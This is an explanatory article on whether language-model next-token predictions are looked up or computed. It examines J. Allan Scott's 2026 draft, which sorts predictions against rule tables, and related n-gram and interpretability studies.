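# Retrieved, selected and computed next-token predictions in language models: how they are told apart and measured

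## What it means to look up or compute a next token

A language model is a program that continues text. At each step, it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Some of its predictions look as if they could have come from a table. For example, a simple count of phrases in English books would also give "time" after "once upon a". Others depend on so much of the preceding text that no list of phrases would contain them. *What a Transformer Retrieves and What It Computes*, a 2026 draft by the independent researcher J. Allan Scott, compares each prediction with a stored table of simple rules. A prediction is retrieved if at least one rule ranks it first, selected if the table lists it but no rule ranks it first, and computed (Scott's word is "composed") if the table does not list it.

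These labels describe the result of a comparison. Whether they also describe what happens inside the model is a harder question, and answering it requires some background on how a model produces a token.

### How a transformer arrives at a token

Virtually all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose parts *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes. The network first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention heads and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). Attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text. Each head computes a weight for every token so far and adds up transformed copies of their vectors in proportion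 to those weights. The MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons compares the current vector with a learned pattern and adds a learned output vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds.

Each part adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, rather than overwriting what came before. Ferrando and colleagues take this view from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). After the last layer, the vector at the final position is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP block. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the small models in Scott's study, that sum has 49 terms when each attention block and MLP block counts as one, and far more when each head and neuron does.

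The model compares this final residual vector, *r*, with a fixed output vector, *U*, for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. This inner product, *r* · *U*, is the token's score, or logit (some models add a constant). The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives the next-token distribution. The token with the highest logit is the top token. A chat program may draw a token at random from the distribution instead of always taking the top one, but research on lookup and computation mostly concerns the top token.

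In a toy example with two-number vectors, suppose the final residual vector is (2, 1) and the output vectors are (1.5, 1) for "time", (1, 0.5) for "midnight" and (−1, 0) for "bicycle". The logits are then 4, 2.5 and −2, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 82%, 18% and 0.2%. If the residual vector is the sum of (0.5, 1) from an attention head and (1.5, 0) from an MLP block, the head's contribution to the logit of "time", or its vote for that token, is 1.75. The MLP block's vote is 2.25, and the two add up to 4.

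The split is a little less clean in real models than in the toy case. Models usually rescale the vector before the final comparison by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so the components' contributions add up only if that factor is held at its value from that run. The components also aren't independent, since later ones take the outputs of earlier ones as input.

### N-gram rules and induction rules

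An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the last token from the ones before it by counting. Suppose a collection of children's stories contains "the tired dog" 200 times, followed by "slept" in 90 of those cases. The rule gives "slept" a probability of 90/200, or 45%, using only these counts and not the meaning of the words.

Longer phrases quickly become too rare to count, so *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), the source of the tired dog example, uses a larger family of rules. A rule can keep each token of the context, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. Dropping "tired" gives a rule that counts what follows "the dog". Replacing it with a wildcard gives a rule that counts what follows "the", any one word and "dog", so occurrences of "the brown dog" and "the furry dog" in the collection count as well. With up to seven tokens of context,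 there are 378 distinct rules.

An induction rule finds an earlier place in the current context where the most recent tokens also occurred, and copies what came next. If a story introduces a character with the made-up name "Zorvath Quell" and "Zorvath" appears again some pages later, the rule predicts "Quell". It needs only the prompt, not a text collection, so it can make this prediction even though counts from published English would not help.

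The same idea applies to counting as well as copying. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), a study of transformers on artificial languages, found that large transformers gave predictions close to those of an n-gram table compiled from the prompt alone. It measured closeness by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. On average, the transformers' predictions were closer to those from 3-gram counts (0.21) than to the language's true next-token distribution (0.36). The table was not stored in the weights, since its counts depend on the prompt, so whatever stands in for those counts inside the network has to be computed while the model runs.

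### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a model "looked up" a token can mean that its output agrees with a table, that it memorised the text in training, or that the mechanism inside it is a stored association. For "time" after "once upon a", all three are probably true, which may be why people treat them as the same claim. This causes problems in cases where only some of them are true.

Agreement with a table is the easiest of these to measure. Nguyen trained transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, and on Wikipedia. For each context, Nguyen then picked the rule that best fit the prediction the model had already made. The rule's top token matched the model's in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia, which is high for such crude rules. Nguyen notes in a footnote that this match describes the predictions but does not explain them. An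 explanation would have to predict in advance which rule will fit and why.

A model's prediction can be memorised without agreeing with a phrase table. In an invented example, the training data includes many copies of a local history page stating that the lock-keeper at a certain bridge in 1911 was named Ephraim, and the model completes the sentence correctly. A table of short phrases built from other text, or one that keeps only frequent phrases, would list "after", "John" and "the" as continuations of "was named", but not "Ephraim". Scott's sorting rule would then label the prediction computed, although it is a clear case of memorisation.

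The reverse case is a common phrase that any table predicts but that the model produces in another way. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," a count of English text gives "Thursday". A model could produce the same token because it stored that sequence, or because it learned a general step for continuing lists that works equally well on lists absent from its training text. Scott's measurements give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Even where a single n-gram rule reproduces the token, roughly 45 components contribute to the winning logit in the two Qwen2.5-0.5B models, so no single component corresponds to the table's row. This evidence is limited, because a network can spread one stored association over many components.

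The usual candidate for where a transformer stores associations is the MLP block. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation, which goes back to work by Geva and others in 2021, that treats each neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's incoming weights are a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights are the value it adds when the key matches. This is a kind of lookup, but it differs from looking up an entry in a table because many keys match at once, each to its own degree, and the prediction depends on the sum of all their values plus whatever the attention heads have added.

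These claims are easily confused, even in the field's most familiar example, the completion of "the capital of France is" with "Paris". Scott's draft says that on the models studied the route to this answer is a mixture rather than a clean lookup, and that constraining the answer to a single word pushes it into the computed class. The draft's companion guide, *Projective Incidence Calculus* (2026), opens by saying much the same, but later uses "Paris" as its worked example of a retrieved token, partly because a rule in the table has it as first choice and partly because a single component inside the model already ranks it top. The second reason concerns mechanism, which is not part of the definition of "retrieved".

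### Any model could be a table

A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum context length has finitely many possible inputs. In theory, someone could run it on every input and record the top token each time. The resulting table would reproduce the model's top tokens by lookup alone. Since a table could have given any of these tokens, that possibility is not enough on its own to distinguish lookup from computation.

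*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that converses by lookup alone. Block considers every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, a set that is enormous but finite. Programmers with unlimited patience store the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. At each turn, the machine finds a stored string that begins with the conversation so far and types the next sentence from it. It would converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, yet Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, because it matters how the system produces the behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses the machine in relation to language models and compares its operation to a hash table lookup.

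McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the table need not come from a team of writers. If a working computational model of a mind existed, it could be automatically rewritten as the table, and one could not then dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table program is intelligent too. The point is useful here whatever one's view on intelligence. A list made by running a transformer on every possible context is a lookup table, but a computation produced every row. Someone who inspected only the search for the right row would miss that computation.

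Distinguishing looking up from computing therefore takes more than showing that a table is possible, and the most obvious addition is a limit on the table's size. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so there are more than 10³³¹ possible contexts of exactly 64 tokens. The model has only about half a billion parameters, so it cannot contain a list of those contexts in any form. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) uses this sort of reasoning to define memorising and knowing. A system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of different outputs it can give, and it knows a domain if its description stays fixed while the number of outputs grows without bound. A multiplication table needs 100 entries for single-digit numbers and 10,000 for numbers up to a hundred, but the written procedure for multiplication stays the same length. Block's machine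 would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of 100 words over a vocabulary of 10,000.

Choi accepts an odd consequence of his definition. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width needs roughly twice the parts for twice the width, so by this definition it computes sums but does not "know" addition, even if its outputs are identical to those of a program that does. The definition also describes what happens as a domain grows without limit, while a trained transformer has a fixed context length. Choi replies that a large enough domain will do in practice, which is reasonable but leaves the tester to decide how large. Ruling out a complete table also does not rule out a partial one. A model could still use something like a short table for common phrases and handle the rest another way.

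Testing on new inputs is more direct. The table of single-digit products has no row for 13 × 12, so a system that answers correctly must have used something other than the rows. Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find inputs that are really new to them. Even then, success on an unfamiliar product shows that the model has a general method for that product, but not that it uses the method on 2 × 2, where a memorised answer would be enough.

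Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats the dispute over whether language models are look-up tables as a question about what kind of algorithm they run. His alternative to table lookup is processing that uses representations. He gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, the system must be able to use that information, using it must support behaviour that holds up when conditions change a little, and the state must help cause that behaviour. Researchers can test the causal condition by changing the state and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the state's supposed content. Yetman concludes that such processing partly drives the behaviour of language models, so the same model may also do plenty of lookup.

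Of these options, Scott's sorting rule uses the limit on size. Its table holds counts for short runs of tokens, copying rules and a few rules of grammar, and it stays the same for every context in a test. A prediction therefore counts as "computed" if it is absent from this table, and Scott acknowledges that a richer table would leave fewer predictions in that class.

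## Sorting each prediction against a table of rules

Scott sorts a model's predictions with fieldrun, his own open-source program. It needs a model, a table of rules and a set of contexts, which are passages of text that break off at some point. For each context, fieldrun runs the model, takes its top token and checks where that token stands among the tokens the rules propose. It does not compare the prediction with the word that came next in the passage, so retrieved and computed tokens alike can be right or wrong.

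### What goes into the table

The table combines n-gram counts, copying rules and, optionally, some grammar rules. The n-gram part has separate tables for runs of four, three, two and one tokens. Scott's wording leaves unclear whether these lengths include the predicted token, as they usually do in n-gram work. If they do, the four-token table predicts from the previous three tokens, and the one-token table uses no context and lists the most common tokens, which would make words like "the" and "of" candidates everywhere. If they don't, each table uses one more token of context, so even the one-token table predicts from the previous token.

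For copying, the table stores what Scott calls induction thresholds. He does not define them, but they probably set how long a repetition must be before the rule copies what followed it. With a threshold of one token, a repeated "the" would be enough for the rule to propose the word that followed an earlier "the", while a threshold of three would require three tokens in a row to be repeated.

The grammar rules cover closed-class words, which belong to small groups, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, that rarely gain new members. One rule might propose "the", "a" and "her" after "into". Scott does not list the rules he used or say which of his runs included them.

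The counts can come from a corpus table, which is built from a collection of text, or from a "model-captured" table, which the main measurements on the Qwen models use. Neither the draft nor its companion guide, *Projective Incidence Calculus*, explains how Scott made the captured table, but the name suggests that he ran a model over some text and recorded its predictions after each short run of tokens. If so, the table would reflect the model's predictions rather than the patterns of written English, and high agreement with it would partly show that the model is consistent with itself. Scott adds only that the two Qwen models can share one captured table because they have the same vocabulary.

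### From top token to class

Each rule that applies to a context gives a ranked list of tokens, and the candidate set is all of these lists combined. The model's top token is retrieved if it ranks first in at least one list, selected if it appears only lower down, and computed if it appears in no list. Coverage, the share of predictions that fall inside the candidate set, is the retrieved share plus the selected share.

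For an invented example, treat each word as one token and take the context "Marta painted the boathouse until dusk, then walked back to the". A very small table might contain these entries for it:

| Rule | What it matches | Proposed tokens, first choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Four-token counts | "back to the" | house, car, office |
| Three-token counts | "to the" | house, top, door |
| Two-token counts | "the" | first, same, house |
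| Copying rule | the earlier "the" | boathouse |

The candidate set has eight tokens. If the model's top token is "house", the prediction is retrieved, because "house" ranks first in two of the lists. If it is "car", the prediction is selected, because the four-token rule lists "car" but ranks "house" above it. If it is "jetty", the prediction is computed, because "jetty" is outside the candidate set. A jetty is a sensible place to walk to from a boathouse, but that clue is near the start of the sentence, too far back for the counts to include it.

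A prediction counts as retrieved if it matches the top token of any rule, even if other rules have different top tokens. In the example, "house", "first" and "boathouse" would all count as retrieved, although we can't determine from the table which of them the model will predict. Calling a prediction retrieved is therefore a weaker claim than saying that the table would have predicted it.

The labels also depend on the rules' settings. If the copying rule required two matching tokens instead of one, it would no longer propose "boathouse", because "to the" does not appear earlier in the text. A model's prediction of "boathouse" would then be labeled computed instead of retrieved, even though the model had not changed.

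The name "selected" needs some care too, because the model is never given a shortlist to select from. It scores its whole vocabulary as usual, and fieldrun checks afterwards whether the top token is in the retrieved set. Scott nevertheless describes most of the model's work as choosing within that set. In the Qwen study, the set has about 540 of the vocabulary's 151,936 tokens. If these are mostly common tokens, the set will contain many predictions whatever the model is doing. Scott does not report how often the top token falls in a fixed list of the 540 most common tokens, which would be a useful comparison.

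Later in the draft, Scott defines the classes without the table. Under this definition, a prediction is retrieved if at least one component of the model would pick the winning token on its own votes, and computed if none would. The definition has no class for selected tokens. It also counts as retrieved 16% of the predictions that the table comparison labels computed in the coding model, and 24% in the general one. The shares below all come from the table comparison.

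### What the accuracy checks establish

Scott reports two checks on the software. In one, fieldrun's version of the rules gave the same predictions as a reference version at all 500 positions tested. In the other, fieldrun's reimplementation of the transformer gave the same top token as the original model at all 200 positions tested for GPT-2 and all 32 for Qwen2.5. Scott says the output for the Pythia models passed a similar check but gives no count.

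These checks make ordinary programming errors less likely to explain the results. However, the Qwen test covers only 32 positions, so an error that changed 5% of top tokens would still go undetected about one time in five (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). With 200 positions, it would almost never go undetected.

Neither check shows that the model uses the rules. The reimplemented network includes every attention head and MLP block, so it produces all of the predictions by itself, and deleting the table would not change any of them. Scott's description of the table and the network as "two halves that together reproduce" the model misleadingly suggests that each produces some of the predictions. The check on the table compares two programs that apply the same rules, so both would still have agreed at all 500 positions if Scott had filled the table with random word pairs.

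The checks support the claims that the top tokens in the study are the real model's top tokens and that fieldrun applies the rules as written. That is enough to measure agreement between the model and the rules. Determining whether anything in the network corresponds to the rules requires other evidence, such as the effect of removing components.

### The measured shares

The main study uses two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. One is a general assistant and the other is for writing code. Scott ran both on ordinary text and on program code, using roughly 300 to 500 contexts of at most 64 tokens each. On ordinary text, about 25% of the predictions were retrieved, 60% selected and 15% computed. Coverage was lower on code.

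He then repeated the sorting on four sizes of Pythia, a family of models released in 2023 for research on how language models change with scale. These runs used a corpus table and passages of book prose. The draft also includes one Qwen run with a corpus table.

| Model | Source of the table | Computed (%) | Selected (%) | Retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, two versions | model-captured | about 15 | about 60 | about 25 |
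| Qwen2.5-0.5B | corpus | 12.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-70M | corpus | 7.8 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Pythia-160M | corpus | 10.0 | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| Pythia-410M | corpus | 11.6 | 51.6 | 36.8 |
| Pythia-1B | corpus | 14.8 | 49.6 | 35.6 |

The two Qwen rows suggest that Scott's method of capturing a table from the model did not inflate its coverage. If that table were full of the model's own predictions, we might expect it to cover far more of them than counts from ordinary text do, but the computed share is about 15% with the model-captured table and 12.8% with the corpus table. This comparison assumes that both runs used similar text, which is not certain. Scott says in the caption that the Qwen rows use a model-captured table on ordinary text, although one of them is labelled "corpus", and he does not say separately which passages that run used.

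Within the Pythia family, the computed share rises with size, from 7.8% to 14.8%, and Scott concludes that bigger models compute more. The retrieved share stays between 35.6% and 36.8%. The selected share falls by 7 points from the smallest model to the largest, exactly as much as the computed share rises. So the largest model predicts a rule's first choice as often as the smallest does, but its remaining predictions are more often tokens that the table doesn't list.

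One explanation is that larger models make better use of the earlier parts of the passage, as in the "jetty" example. Another is that they have memorised more long passages. The sorting does not distinguish between these explanations, because it also counts memorised tokens such as the lock-keeper's name as computed.

Qwen2.5-0.5B has a larger computed share than the similarly sized Pythia-410M (15% against 11.6%), but this gap cannot be attributed to the models. Scott warns against comparing levels between the two families. The main Qwen measurement and the Pythia measurements differ in the source of the table and in the kind of text, and Scott says that the book prose gives higher coverage. The families also divide text into tokens differently, so a phrase that fits in a four-token rule for one may not fit for the other.

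In a chart in the web version of the companion guide, *Projective Incidence Calculus*, the computed share drops from 15% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 7.8% for the smallest Pythia model before it starts to rise, but the caption describes it as growing "from Qwen2.5-0.5B through the Pythia ladder". According to the caption, only the computed values are measurements, and the division of the rest into retrieved and selected is schematic. The figures in the draft are therefore the ones to use.

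All of these results are limited to contexts of at most 64 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. Names and phrases have little room to recur in so short a text, so copying rules have few chances to apply. The model also lacks distant clues that might otherwise lead it to predict tokens the table does not list. These effects shift the shares in different directions. Scott says he has not tested longer contexts or models much larger than a billion parameters.

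### How much of this could be chance

A different set of passages would have given somewhat different percentages. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* measured on *n* independent contexts is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 300 contexts, the margin for a computed share of 15% is about 4 points, so the true share for that kind of text could plausibly be from 11% to 19%. The margin is about 5 points for a retrieved share of 25% and 5.5 points for a selected share of 60%. Scott calls the numbers indicative rather than precise.

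Scott gives the sample size as roughly 300, but the exact percentages in his results point to 500. For example, 12.8% of 300 contexts would be 38.4, while 12.8% of 500 is exactly 64. All fifteen exact percentages correspond to whole numbers of contexts out of 500. Other parts of the study clearly used fewer. When Scott compares margins between the classes on Pythia-160M, he has only 13 computed tokens, whereas 10% of 500 would be 50.

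With 500 contexts per model, the differences between the Pythia sizes are as follows:

| Comparison | Rise in computed share (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 70M to 160M | 2.2 | −1.3 to 5.7 |
| 160M to 410M | 1.6 | −2.2 to 5.4 |
| 410M to 1B | 3.2 | −1.0 to 7.4 |
| 70M to 1B | 7.0 | 3.1 to 10.9 |

There is decent evidence that the 1B model has a larger computed share than the 70M model on this text and with this table. The difference between them is clearly different from zero, and it would still be with only 300 contexts each, when the interval would run from about 2 to 12 points. The evidence that the share rises at every step is weaker. The four values increase with model size, but none of the differences between neighbouring sizes is clearly different from zero, so any one of them could be noise.

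These intervals are calculated as if each model had a separate sample. Scott probably ran all four models on the same passages, in which case a better test would count how many predictions changed class in each direction. The rise from 39 to 50 computed predictions between 70M and 160M is unlikely to be chance if 11 predictions became computed and none stopped being computed, but it means very little if 40 became computed and 29 stopped. Scott reports only the totals, so the differences between neighbouring model sizes may be better supported than the table suggests.

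The margins may also be too narrow. If many of the contexts come from the same few books, they resemble one another and carry less information than 500 unrelated passages would. The draft also tests only one trained network per size. A second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start might have a different computed share, and testing the first one on more passages would not show how different. The Pythia sizes also differ in shape as well as in parameter count. The 1B model has 128 attention heads and the 410M model has 384, so a difference between them may not come from size alone.

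### A quarter or a half

On the Qwen models, only about 25% of the predictions match the first choice of any rule in Scott's table. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in his introduction that the table "reconstructs roughly half of the model's predictions" without any matrix arithmetic.

The reconstruction rate is about twice the retrieved share. It should be no higher than the retrieved share if a program reconstructed predictions in the obvious way, by deciding in advance which rule to use in each situation (say, the longest n-gram with enough counts) and taking that rule's first choice. Every correctly reconstructed token would then also count as retrieved. The program might still miss some retrieved tokens, because a retrieved token only has to match some rule, and the program might have used a different one.

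The figure of one half might come from another model or an easier kind of text, which could account for some of the gap. But even on book prose, with the higher coverage that Scott reports for it, the retrieved share for the Pythia models never goes above 37%. The reconstruction might also add up the scores from several rules, so that a token can win overall without being any rule's first choice, for example by coming second on every list. This would have to happen for at least a quarter of all predictions to close the gap on the Qwen models, which seems like a lot.

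The gap could also come from the definition. Scott writes that a token is retrieved if it is the first choice of "a single" rule. This most naturally means "at least one", which is also the only reading under which his three classes cover every case. But if the program requires exactly one rule, a token that several rules agree on, like "house" in the boathouse example, would not count as retrieved. Those are often the easiest predictions for a table to get right. If the program classified them as selected instead, the table could reconstruct half of the predictions while the retrieved share stayed at 25%. This is a guess, but anyone with the code could check it quickly.

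A figure of one half is conceivable, since Nguyen's n-gram rules matched well over half of the models' top tokens on both text collections tested. But Nguyen chose among hundreds of rules after seeing each prediction and took the counts from the models' own training data. Both make agreement easier, so we cannot infer from this result how well Scott's smaller table would do.

If half of the predictions match a rule's first choice, the retrieved share would be twice what Scott reports, and the selected share would be about 35% instead of 60%. The computed share would stay the same, because it depends only on whether a token is in the table at all.

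### The status of the draft

The draft is undated, but the companion guide, dated June 14, 2026, lists it as a 2026 manuscript. There is no sign that the draft has been peer reviewed, and no later version under the same title seems to have appeared by October 2026. Scott, the only author, says he did the work in a personal capacity, without sponsorship from his employer, the educational publisher Vista Higher Learning.

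Scott also acknowledges using AI systems extensively. He used Grok and Claude to brainstorm and work through the mathematical derivations, and Claude to help design, write and run the measuring programs that produced the results. He says he checked all the derivations and results himself and takes responsibility for any errors.

The measurements may still be right, but the main safeguard so far is one person's checking of his own work. He wrote the code with an AI system's help, and nobody else appears to have reproduced the results. A reviewer would normally ask an author to fix the problems with the sample size, the mislabelled Qwen row and the figure of one half.

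Other researchers can at least check Scott's results. According to the draft, the program is public under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and the exact passages and tables behind the route shares are public too. Once the model and the table are in fieldrun's format, a single command repeats the sorting. A second researcher could use the program to count how many rules agree on each retrieved token, or run all four Pythia models on several thousand passages instead of 500. With 5,000 passages per model, the margin of error on a 15% share would fall to about 1 percentage point.

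## How much the shares depend on the table

In the boathouse example, "jetty" counts as computed partly because each rule lists at most three tokens. If each rule kept twenty, the list for "back to the" might well include "jetty", and the same prediction would count as selected.

Adding entries to the table can turn computed predictions into selected or retrieved ones, but never the reverse. Every prediction counts as computed if the table is empty, and none does if the table proposes the whole vocabulary. Scott therefore calls the 15% an upper bound for his table. The model may compute a larger share than that, since it may also compute tokens that the table happens to list, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,".

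The draft also calls the computed share "irreducible", which is hard to reconcile with a share that shrinks as the table grows. It would be irreducible only if it stopped shrinking at some point, and the draft does not report how it changes with the table's size. Nguyen describes the extreme case of a table with one rule for each token in the vocabulary, which always predicts that token. Whatever the model predicted, one of the rules would match it, so every prediction would count as retrieved even though no rule uses the context.

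### What a list of common tokens would cover

Scott's candidate sets of about 540 tokens cover about 85% of the Qwen models' top tokens on ordinary text. Even a single list of 540 common tokens, used for every context, would cover some of them.

Zipf's law gives a rough idea of how much. It is the rule of thumb that the second most common word in a text occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. If it holds exactly for tokens, the *k* most common tokens in a vocabulary of *V* make up this share of running text:

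(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*V*)

Each sum is about 0.577 more than the natural logarithm of its last denominator. The sum is 6.87 for 540 tokens and 12.51 for Qwen's 151,936 tokens, so the fixed list would cover 6.87/12.51, or about 55%, of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, about the size of Pythia's, it would cover about 60%.

This is a rough calculation, not a count of real text, and it depends heavily on how steeply token frequencies fall. If the token at rank *r* had a frequency proportional to 1/*r*^0.9 instead of 1/*r*, the list would cover only 40% of text in Qwen's vocabulary, and with 1/*r*^1.1 it would cover 70%. The estimate also assumes that the model's top tokens are as varied as the tokens in running text, but they are probably less varied. For example, before an unfamiliar name, a model may spread its probability over hundreds of possible names,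 which leaves a common word like "the" as the most likely token. The fixed list would then cover a larger share of the model's top tokens than of the text.

If 55% is about right, the context-dependent rules add about 30 percentage points of coverage. Under the same law, a fixed list would need about 23,000 tokens to reach 85%, while Scott's rules reach it with 540.

The baseline casts more doubt on the "selected" category. If the fixed list were the entire table, with a single rule that ranks tokens by frequency, the most common token would count as retrieved and make up 8% of text under Zipf's law. The other 539 tokens would count as selected and make up 47%, even though the table ignores the context. The remaining 45% would count as computed. A selected share of 60% is therefore weak evidence that the model chooses among options that the context suggests. The retrieved share of 25% is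 less affected, because always guessing the most common token would match only about 8% of the text.

### Longer rules

Nguyen comes closest to measuring how agreement changes when the table grows and the model stays the same. For a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, Nguyen varied how many of the preceding tokens the rules could use. The table shows how often a rule's top token matched the model's, in per cent:

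| Tokens of context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting rule | 30.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Longest match | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The first row uses whichever rule came closest to the model's prediction. The earlier 79% figure comes from a slightly different measure of closeness. If every unmatched prediction counted as computed, the computed share would drop from 70% to 22% along this row without any change to the model. Going from six tokens to seven still adds 4 points to the matched share, so the computed share shows no sign of levelling off yet.

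Some of this rise could be luck, since there are 378 rules to choose from at seven tokens and only two at one token. To check, Nguyen also compared the full probability distributions. The average distance between the model and the best rule fell from 0.74 to 0.27, where 0 means identical. Rules that each predict a single token with certainty could not do this, because any such rule is at least 0.5 away from a model that divides its probability evenly between two tokens. So the longer rules do describe the model better.

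The second row uses a rule fixed in advance: always use the longest run of preceding tokens, up to the limit, that occurs in the training data. This rule matches 57% of the model's top tokens on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia, so Scott's reconstruction figure of one half would be plausible for a table of training counts.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on length by searching a text collection for the longest run of tokens that matches the end of the context, then counting what came next each time. The collection was 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public set of web pages, books, code and other text, after filtering out documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. This method predicted the next token of human-written documents correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a conventional 5-gram table built from the same data. For more than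 half of the tokens, the matching run had only one continuation in the collection, and that continuation was correct 75% of the time.

A table of this kind is far larger than the models in Scott's study. At the 7 bytes per token that Liu and colleagues report, their index takes up about 2.5 terabytes, while Pythia-1B takes up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The model cannot contain the table, so agreement between them can't mean that the model stores the same entries. This limits how large a table can usefully be. With a very small table, almost every prediction looks computed, and as the table grows, more of them look retrieved until almost all do, whatever the network does.

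### Who finds the row

Agreement also depends on how a program uses the entries, and some of the methods that agree best rely heavily on computation outside the table. In *In-Context Language Learning*, a small network that learned to weight counts for runs of one, two and three tokens came closer to the large transformer's predictions than plain 3-gram counts did (a distance of 0.16 against 0.21). The extra agreement came from the learned weighting rather than from longer runs.

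*Beyond Self-Attention* (Pather, 2024) goes further in this direction by using continuations taken from Shakespeare's plays to approximate a small model trained on the plays to predict one character at a time. For the prompt "And only l", Pather's program runs the model and records the output of an MLP block. It then finds other ten-character strings in the plays that give a similar output, such as "friendly l" and "t basely l", and counts which characters follow them. Usually it does this for all six MLP blocks and takes a weighted sum of the results. Over 20,000 prompts, the average Hellinger distance between the approximation and the model's predictions was 0.17, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

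The agreement is close, but the prompts came from the plays, so the matching strings can include the prompt, as they do in the example. More importantly, the model's MLP blocks determine which strings count as similar. The continuations come from a table, but finding the right rows requires running much of the network, so good agreement with such a table is no evidence that the model avoids computation.

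### Agreement with the model and with human text

The 47% from *Infini-gram* measures how often a table predicts what people wrote, while Scott's shares measure how often a table contains what a model predicted. Either figure can be higher than the other.

A rule can match the model's prediction even when that prediction is wrong. One of Nguyen's test stories continues "Roxy loved to" with "climb", but both the model and the best-fitting rule predict "play". Across the TinyStories test set, the best rules match the model's top token 78% of the time, while the model predicts the story's next token 69.6% of the time.

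A table can also be right where a model is wrong. Liu and colleagues looked at tokens in human-written text that the Llama-2 models had given very low probabilities. Their table correctly predicted more than 20% of these tokens, and about half of those for which it had recorded only one continuation. Since the table and the models succeed on partly different tokens, the table's 47% accuracy does not measure how often it would match a model's predictions, and it can't be compared with Scott's 25% retrieved.

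A prediction can also fail to match the table for several reasons. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models? (2024)* trained transformers on text generated from n-gram tables with arbitrary probabilities, so a table of counts was exactly the right model. The transformers predicted worse than methods based on counting. Some mismatches may therefore occur because the model learned the counts imperfectly, rather than because it did something more sophisticated.

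Some predictions in Scott's computed class may be close to noise. Nguyen trained the same model five times, changing only the order of the training data. A simple rule usually described the predictions well where the five versions gave similar ones, even for rare contexts, but no single rule could fit all five where they disagreed. If many predictions in Scott's computed class would change with the order of the training data, "genuinely computed" is too strong a label for them. Repeating the sorting on several versions of one model, trained on the same data in different orders, would show how many there are.

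### Why larger models leave the table more often

A separate study supports the trend that Scott found across the four Pythia models, though not necessarily his conclusion that larger models compute more.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) compared the same four models with a bigram table, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. The comparison used surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, which is higher for less expected tokens. The correlation between the model's surprisals and the table's fell from 0.737 for Pythia-70M to 0.690, 0.650 and 0.632 for Pythia-1B. A fixed table of very short rules does fit the larger models less well.

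However, the larger models have not lost the bigram table. Chang and Bergen searched each model for a small subset of parameters that would reproduce bigram predictions when all the others, except the embeddings and normalisation parameters, were set to zero. In every model, the best subset's surprisals correlated with the table's at more than 0.95, and about 10 million parameters were enough whatever the model's size. In Pythia-1B, a subset with 0.17% of the parameters reached a correlation of 0.959. These results call for some caution because the search could also find fairly good subsets in untrained networks, especially ones given trained embeddings. But they suggest that larger models keep the simple associations and add something else.

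That addition could be computation, but it could also be longer stored patterns. Nguyen's results for models of three sizes trained on Wikipedia point towards longer patterns. The figures show how often the best-fitting rule matched the model's top token, in per cent:

| Tokens of context in the rules | 160M model | 420M model | 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
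| 5 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 58.5 |
| 7 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

Rules with up to three tokens of context fit the largest model slightly worse than the smallest, while rules with five or more fit it slightly better. Scott's n-gram rules use three or four tokens at most, which is near the length where this difference reverses. On this evidence, whether larger models seem more or less like a table could depend on the length of the rules in the table.

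The differences are small, and Nguyen describes the results across all the measures as mixed. They also correspond more closely to Scott's retrieved share than to his computed share, and the retrieved share hardly changes with size either. A direct comparison would require the share of top tokens that appear nowhere in the longer rules' lists.

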